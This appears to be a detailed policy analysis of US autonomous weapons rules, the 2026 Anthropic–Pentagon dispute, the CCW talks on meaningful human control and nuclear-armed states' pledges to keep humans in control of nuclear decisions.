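Outsiders know little about how strict the reviewers are. Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that no part of the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon approved. Horowitz confirmed this in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Allen took it as perhaps the strongest proof that the review was demanding. It could equally show that people misunderstood the rules, since Horowitz reports that many inside the Pentagon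 believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. After the 2023 revision, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

### Does the directive keep a human in the loop?

The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz says that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and that the words "human in the loop" were intentionally left out. The Phalanx, a ship's gun, already fires by itself in automatic mode.

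Senior officers have often described the policy differently. CSIS quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone technology who said in February 2021 that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement "at some point". Two months later, the general in charge of Army Futures Command said that current policy required a person in any decision to use lethal force against another human. Allen says that the colonel was wrong. Some of the defensive weapons the colonel thought were forbidden did not need a senior review.

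In the most recent example, from June 2026, a Defense Department official said in a statement to NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This misdescribes the directive, which explains how to get autonomous weapons approved. These weapons by definition need no operator to approve their targets.

The official's statement makes sense only if the loop includes the decision to send the weapon into battle. Horowitz also thinks a person is always responsible for the use of force in that wider sense, but for this reason he wants officials to stop talking about loops. The public will probably take "always in the loop" to mean that somebody approves each attack.

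The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes a position between these two, arguing that in practice commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon, intervene in its operation and override it. Parts of the directive support this. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the 2023 version adopts a Pentagon principle that calls for the ability to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

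But not all autonomous weapons are supervised. Horowitz describes a missile that uses image recognition to find its own target where communications are cut off, so nobody could overrule it after launch. If he is right that the policy permits this missile, then the policy does not always require a person on the loop either.

### Where the drafters got their ideas

There is little evidence that the Pentagon borrowed its standard from nuclear command, or that it was reacting to accidents with air-defence weapons.

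The 2012 version lists seven other Pentagon documents as references, covering cybersecurity, buying weapons, non-lethal weapons, transfers to other countries, the law of war and training. None is about nuclear weapons, but such a list shows which rules apply, not what the drafters were thinking about. The Pentagon's different treatment of nuclear weapons is a better reason to doubt that the directive has a nuclear origin. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy promises a human "in the loop", and Horowitz presents this as the exception to the policy he helped to write.

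Air defence shaped part of the directive. The exemption for supervised weapons used against "time-critical or saturation attacks" fits the guns and missile batteries that the United States already had, and Scharre's commentary mentions Aegis and the Army's Patriot as weapons with several levels of autonomy. This shows that the drafters made room for existing air defences, but not that they learned from those systems' failures. CNAS (2017), a report from the think tank where Scharre works, drew lessons from the Patriot accidents of 2003, but it appeared more than four years after the directive.

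In Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre gives a legal reason for keeping people involved: humans, but not machines, are legal agents under the rules of war. That fits a policy that focuses more on making someone responsible for a weapon than on having someone check each shot.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon clashed with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over the company's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a company setting limits on military operations. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

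The two sides could not simply agree to follow existing policy because the directive bans no autonomous weapon. "Any lawful purpose" would therefore include weapons that choose their own targets, provided they passed the review. Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the government had set for itself. If the directive had required a human in the loop, as the official told NOTUS in June that it did, Anthropic's condition on weapons would have restricted the Pentagon very little. The Pentagon could still have objected on principle, since elected governments have a reasonable claim to decide such things themselves.

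ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Horowitz, introduces the dispute as having "enormous heat and almost no light". It treats generals' excessive trust in their dashboards as a greater danger than killer drones. The dashboards probably do not count as weapons, in which case the directive would do little about that danger.

President Donald Trump has since made the Pentagon's position government policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. These requirements apply to other companies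 as well as Anthropic, whatever the outcome in court.

### An update due in September

The same memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. It specifies little about what the new version should contain. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI. AI systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor who can step in would satisfy that definition, so it does not require anyone's approval in advance. The memorandum does not mention the standard of human judgement.

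The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have decided not to release it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so part of the policy could stay secret even if the directive is published.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump's order. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update would lead to mistaken attacks on US troops, allies or civilians. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would restrict or end US access to its bases. He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He had received no reply when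 NOTUS spoke to him a few days after he sent the letter.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not as worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is plausible for weapons that might hit US troops. It is less reassuring about mistakes that harm foreign civilians, since the military suffers less from them. He did think Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

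The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would do some of this. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved the rules. For the rules to become law, the full Senate and the House would have to agree on a text, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override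 his veto.

A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. But the bill uses the directive's key phrase and, as NOTUS notes, does not detail what the human judgement would look like. The Pentagon could therefore go on deciding how much judgement is appropriate, unless Congress or a court objected.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The reported milestones include new career fields for robotics, talks with Congress about the command's powers, and the choice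 of a commander by 7 January, but not a revision of the directive.

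## What is meaningful human control, and have states agreed on it?

The US directive lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgement is appropriate. Many governments, the Red Cross and a large coalition of campaign groups want a stricter international standard called meaningful human control, which requires human involvement in an attack to be informed and effective. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but have not settled whether it will be binding or how much control it should require.

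Progress is slow partly because people who want a human to make the decision to kill have different reasons. Some of these reasons would be satisfied if a commander understood the weapon before launching it, but others seem to require a person to judge every attack.

### Why a person should decide to kill

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave one of the best-known arguments against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this could face trial for a war crime. For the aircraft, Sparrow considered blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine itself, and rejected all three. The programmers may have warned that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, and they cannot foresee everything that a learning system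 will do. The commander never ordered the attack on the surrendering soldiers and could not control the aircraft's choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a country may fight a war only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes, so it is wrong to use a weapon that leaves a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can.

A reckless commander can be held responsible for releasing a weapon that nobody could predict, much as an officer is responsible for scattering mines near a village. It is harder to blame a careful commander who tested the weapon, followed the rules and still saw it kill the wrong people, and doing so would create another of Elish's "moral crumple zones". But ordinary weapons can leave the same gap in responsibility, since there may be nobody to blame when a well-maintained guided bomb develops a fault and hits a house.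 Sparrow's argument therefore seems to show that somebody must understand an autonomous weapon well enough to answer for using it, but not that somebody must approve each shot.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro compared the decision to kill with a court's judgement. He argued that a killing is arbitrary unless someone has considered whether it is justified, and that a machine does not consider this when it checks whether certain conditions hold. He concluded that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill. Making the machine more accurate would not answer this objection, just as a program that predicted verdicts perfectly would not give a defendant a trial.

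Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that states should halt work on lethal robots until they had agreed on rules for them. He thought that a machine that cannot die or understand what death means should not have power over human life. In later work he put more weight on dignity, arguing that a weapon that selects people from sensor data treats them as objects to be processed and leaves them no one to appeal to for mercy.

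Critics of the dignity argument point out that people under artillery fire cannot appeal for mercy either, and that being killed by a soldier who hates you is not dignified. If a machine killed fewer civilians, it would seem odd to reject it to protect the dignity of the extra people who would die without it. This is a strong reply to the claim that killing by machine is always worse. It is a weaker defense of weapons that select people as targets by how they look or move, because an artillery crew at least decides to fire at a particular place. This is one of the Red Cross's main distinctions, as described below.

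The last argument comes from the laws of war. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plan and can change quickly. Destroying a bridge may offer a clear advantage at noon, when enemy tanks are about to cross it, but very little at two o'clock, when the tanks have crossed and refugees are using it. A weapon launched at noon would have to detect both the refugees and the loss of the reason for the attack. This argument could weaken as machines get better at such tasks.

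### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines may eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) compares them with real soldiers, not ideal ones. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them. A robot does not get angry or want revenge. It need not shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until it is surer of a target. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that broke its built-in rules. He has favoured a moratorium over a ban, so that researchers could find out whether such machines are possible.

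If Arkin is right about the machines, the argument from legal judgement is much weaker, although Asaro's objection would remain. Perception is the hard part, because a rule against shooting civilians does not help if the weapon mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle and the governor therefore approves the attack. A software fault could also recur in every copy of the weapon, much as a shared checklist can mislead both members of a launch crew, whereas a frightened soldier endangers the people near one patrol.

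Armed forces have a more practical case against requiring human approval. An officer may have only seconds to stop a missile, as with the ship's gun. An enemy who can jam radio links could also disarm every drone that needs permission to fire, so requiring approval would give the enemy a good reason to jam. Both points are sound, but they justify less than their defenders sometimes suggest. The need for speed mainly supports letting defences fire without approval at missiles and other objects in a small area. A drone that loses contact can turn back, and if it was searching a city for people, missing the attack may be acceptable.

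### From a slogan to a test

The phrase "meaningful human control" became part of the debate largely because of Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. In a 2013 paper, the organisation asked the British government to require such control over individual attacks. A memorandum later that year set out what this involved. The people responsible need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

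Horowitz and Scharre, who both worked on the Pentagon's policy, offered a different list of requirements in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Design, testing and training must ensure that they can control the weapon effectively. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a definition so strict that soldiers have hardly ever met it. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, often had little idea where their bombs would land.

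In a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two claims they expected most people to accept. It is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, or for a person to press "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. To avoid both, they asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

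These lists largely overlap, but they don't specify how much one decision may cover. Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack. In the law of war, however, an attack can involve many shots, and a government could interpret "attack" to include a week of drones searching a province. A commander might then meet every requirement on the list only once, at the start of the week.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what makes control meaningful in a 2018 article, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility and proposed two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, "tracing",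 requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

In a hypothetical strike, a commander wants to destroy ammunition lorries and spare medical ones. Software marks a lorry because it left a depot at night, kept off the main roads and stopped near a known weapons store. An officer sees a box around the lorry and the figure "90%", has 20 seconds to decide, and approves the strike. The lorry was carrying supplies to a clinic, and its driver had avoided the main roads because of shelling.

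Changing only the cargo tests whether the tracking condition is met. Whatever the lorry carried, the software would have marked it, because it responds to routes, and the officer would have pressed the button, because nothing on the screen concerned the cargo. The commander's reason for sparing medical lorries therefore made no difference to what happened, even though a human was in the loop.

Tracing fails too, because the officer, the developers and the commander each understood only part of the system, and nobody understood enough to answer for the strike. The officer took "90%" to mean that nine in ten marked lorries carry ammunition. The developers meant that the software finds 90 percent of the ammunition lorries, and they knew it also marks 10 percent of the other lorries. If 50 of the 1,000 lorries in the area carry ammunition, the software marks 45 of those and 95 of the remaining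 950. Only 45 of the 140 marked lorries, about a third, carry ammunition. The developers did not know how rare ammunition lorries were in this area, or that the officer would get 20 seconds. The commander assumed that an analyst had checked each target.

A commander might launch a missile that spends two hours searching a closed stretch of sea for a class of warship with a radar that no civilian vessel carries. The commander knows the missile's error rate and has confirmed that the area is clear of other ships. Nobody approves the final shot, yet this weapon could satisfy both conditions. The theory therefore rules out some weapons with a human in the loop and permits some without one, which is awkward for both sides.

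The weakness of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is that it sets no threshold for how reliably a system must respond to people's reasons, and an inspector could not determine this by examining a weapon. The account also does little to satisfy Asaro, who wants a person to judge each particular killing. Its conditions are more useful for identifying faults in an arrangement than for certifying that one is good enough.

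### Eleven principles and a rolling text

Diplomats took up the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 the members added a protocol banning blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one state can block a decision.

In 2013 the members asked their chair to convene informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members.

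By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles. The most important are that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under another principle, added that year, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful. This interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so it could mean an officer approving each shot or an engineer setting limits years earlier.

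The word "control" was contentious. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that supports a ban, blames the two countries for objecting to references to human control as a critical issue. The group's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* adds that the experts' 2019 report mentioned ethics but left out human rights and human dignity. Heyns's main argument was therefore dropped from the agreed text early on.

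In 2023 the members gave the experts the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The wording left open whether the result would become a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented.

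By December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined "judgement", the word the Americans preferred, with "control", the word campaigners wanted. Delegations had argued about the phrase's meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). "Context-appropriate" has the same drawback as "appropriate" in the US directive, but the draft listed measures that would give it some content. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure they could deactivate it in time.

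No part of the draft was final until everyone had accepted all of it. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, the last day of their last session. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The table compares the December draft with accounts of the final version from delegates, the Red Cross and the press.

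| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, to ensure that use is lawful |
| Weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No agreed prohibition |
| Limits on targets, time and area | Included | Included |
| Weapon changes its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Left for later discussion |
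| Review of modified weapons | Included | Left for later discussion |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Ability to stop or disable it where feasible |
| Automation bias | Measures to prevent it | Measures to prevent it |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to machines | Cannot pass to machines |

The September text does more to meet the philosophical condition of tracking than that of tracing. Limits on time, area and targets reduce the chance that the facts will change after a commander has decided, as they did for the bridge. But a statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines does not ensure that anyone understands the weapon well enough to take responsibility for its use. The loss of the rule on self-modification affects both conditions, because the weapon may end up pursuing a different mission from the one the commander understood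 at launch.

States eventually agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The report describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack determines the specific target and the timing. The characterisation would therefore cover a drone sent to look for tanks, but not one sent to hit a particular tank at a set time.

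The definition may be less settled than it looks. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the final text covers components "operating together". The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, in combinations nobody fixed in advance. On a literal reading, software that only sometimes feeds such a network could count as part of an autonomous weapon and require a legal review. The definition would then cover some targeting software that the US directive probably excludes, though it is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

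### What the main countries want

Nearly every government that spoke after the September report praised it, but their reasons were hard to reconcile. The positions below come mainly from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

Russia accepts that human control is an important means of complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. This would let a state call almost any arrangement human control. Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

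The United States welcomed the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted experts to spend several more years working out how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. In a working paper of 4 November it argued that a non-binding instrument would be best, because states could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

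China's position is less clear. It supports "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, which commits it to little. In a 2022 working paper it proposed to ban only "unacceptable" weapons, with features such as no human involvement at any stage and no way to stop them once started. Few armies would want such weapons, so the ban would barely restrict them.

India called the agreed elements a strong and balanced foundation and asked for more time to deliberate. It warned against stigmatising new technology and noted that states face different security conditions.

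The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot predict well enough and those that target people directly. Its working paper for the experts' last session also proposes that other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a house that fighters are using. In a separate excerpted text from August 2026, the ICRC urged the experts to keep the prohibitions in the draft.

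This position is stricter than meaningful human control alone. A commander might fully understand an anti-personnel drone and limit it to one field for ten minutes, and the ICRC would still ban it. The reasons are the dignity argument and a practical worry that a sensor cannot reliably tell an active fighter from a civilian, or from a fighter who is wounded or surrendering.

Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Some of these states would accept compromises. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for whatever could win consensus, and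 Switzerland was open to an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

Few states oppose negotiations. On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority vote, adopted a draft resolution calling on the CCW's members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But such a resolution cannot compel the CCW to act, and the five opponents include some of the countries whose weapons matter most.

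### One word at half past three in the morning

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with three plans for what the experts should do next. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year and 25 days of meetings in 2027. A plan with wider support allowed until 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and 10 days of meetings a year.

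Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the 2028 plan. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on Friday afternoon, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. The proposal became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.

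At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

The change of verb mattered because a mandate to negotiate would have committed states to seeking a deal, whereas a mandate to elaborate lets them draft a text while still disputing its purpose. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" also means that an instrument that only explained existing law would fulfil the mandate.

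The adopted final document, which 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes in detail, formally endorses the elements agreed in September. It instructs the experts to produce an instrument that specifies which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. They must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. The timetable is short:

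- The experts meet for 10 days a year, in 2027 on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.
- Their chair reports on progress to the members' annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027.
- The experts submit their report to the 2028 meeting, with a recommendation on the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The experts must adopt that report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The conference also failed to adopt an agenda and rules of procedure, which gives no reason to expect easier agreement next time.

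Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss view has some merit because the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the campaigners are closer to the truth about the main dispute, because nearly 100 states asked for negotiations on binding law and did not get them. During the conference, the ICRC had urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once, and it regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

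States have agreed that control and human judgement are needed to keep autonomous weapons within the law. They have not adopted meaningful human control as a standard, and the agreed text does not require a person to approve an attack. In the text, human control is a means of obeying existing law. A government could therefore accept the text and ask for very little control if it believed, like Arkin, that its machines obeyed the law better than its soldiers did.

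Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they agreed the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the consent of the largest military powers. Løvold thinks states serious about the problem must now do the same. South Africa also wants negotiations, but it warned in September against moving the talks, because rival forums could deepen the divisions. Japan and South Korea want any rules to include the major powers.

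A treaty without the United States, Russia or China would leave their weapons unregulated. A protocol under the CCW might do the same, since protocols bind only the states that join them. Russia and the United States are thus blocking rules that neither would have to accept. One likely reason is that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for countries outside it, and make it harder for their allies to fight alongside them.

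## What have nuclear-armed states promised about AI?

States could not agree in Geneva on how much human control autonomous weapons need, but they have found it easier to promise human control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have done so in some form. The Arms Control Association records no such pledge from the other two, Israel and North Korea.

The pledges are not treaties. All seven states say in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Only some also promise human involvement in "informing" the decision (the warnings and advice that reach a leader) and in "executing" it. This difference matters because AI is being introduced mostly at the informing stage.

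### Comparing the words

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. No later pledge is clearly broader. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes that the 2022 paper does not mention AI and quotes the governments' description of the promise as long-standing policy.

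The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used almost the same words. It promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. A person must therefore also be involved in stopping a nuclear war. Neither document explains which actions are "critical", so the promises might or might not cover software that sorts satellite images for an analyst.

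The sentence then appeared in the first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that the United States launched in February 2023. The final version, from that November, does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan and Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, both note the deletion, but neither explains it. One plausible explanation is that the United States wanted dozens of countries without nuclear weapons to sign, and the clause did not apply to them. A change of policy is less likely, because the United States, Britain and France, joined by Pakistan, endorsed the same sentence again in 2024, in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in Seoul.

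On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only one of these pledges that two rival nuclear powers made together. It is also one of the narrowest, because it doesn't cover anything that happens before or after the decision.

A month later, Congress made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, that using AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions. "Positive" serves the same purpose here as "affirmative" in the missile-defence law of 1987. Unlike that law, section 1638 only states a policy. It does not extend human control to the warnings and advice a president receives.

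The table sorts the statements by what they cover. "Implied" means that the wording assumes a human decision and covers the actions around it.

| Statement | Informing the decision | Decision to use | Executing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
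| Political Declaration, final version, November 2023 | No | No | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | No | Implied | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | No | Implied | Yes, in general terms |
| India, February 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| France, 2026 | Yes, by citing the 2022 paper | Implied | Yes, by citing the 2022 paper |
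| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Implied | Unclear |
| Pakistan, after December 2024 | Only in the Seoul document | Yes | Only in the Seoul document |

The Trump administration's 2026 statement is a little weaker than Biden's. It keeps a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, whereas Biden's kept one for "all actions critical to" informing and executing them. A government could meet the new wording with one person somewhere in the chain of advice. The drafters may only have meant to shorten the sentence.

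Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. This broad statement commits Russia to little in any specific area, because humans can play a decisive role without being required at every step.

China's most recent statement, a white paper from November 2025, calls for people to bear ultimate responsibility and for human control of weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". That phrase reflects the old concern about subordinates acting without permission as much as the newer one about machines. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, which might include decisions to move weapons or put them on alert as well as decisions to use them. Pakistan supports "meaningful human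 control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

### Voting against their own promise

In 2025 Mexico proposed a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

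No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Britain, France and the United States gave their reason in a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They thought the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their 2022 promise. The resolution also mentions that promise, crediting it to Britain and France. Australia shared the complaint about the resolution's balance but supported it.

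Russia's objection was more fundamental. Its delegate argued that any commitment would be speculative because states have no common definition of AI or of human control, and that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter mainly among themselves (United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). The point about definitions is fair, but it applies equally to the pledge Russia made a few months later.

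*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That explains the Western votes better than the missing paragraph on benefits does. A government can quietly reword its own pledge, as Washington did in 2026, but other countries can try to hold it to a demand from the General Assembly.

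The 2026 NPT conference made no further progress. Proposals for human control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, and that the language was later removed entirely. Even without it, the conference failed to agree on a final document, mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions that Iran would not accept (Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026)).

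On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to stay under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

### What the leader sees

The main criticism of these pledges is that a government can keep them even if software shapes the warning a leader receives, the options the leader considers and the time left to decide. Shanahan accepts that a machine must not launch nuclear weapons, but he thinks this danger is well understood and relatively easy to rule out. He worries more about "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. Some of that information may come from software that nobody regards as part of nuclear command, such as a language model an intelligence analyst used to draft a summary.

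Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, writes that algorithms might one day draw up the list of responses for a president who has only minutes to choose. He fears that faster processing will speed up operations so much that people cannot properly oversee the decisions or the plans behind them.

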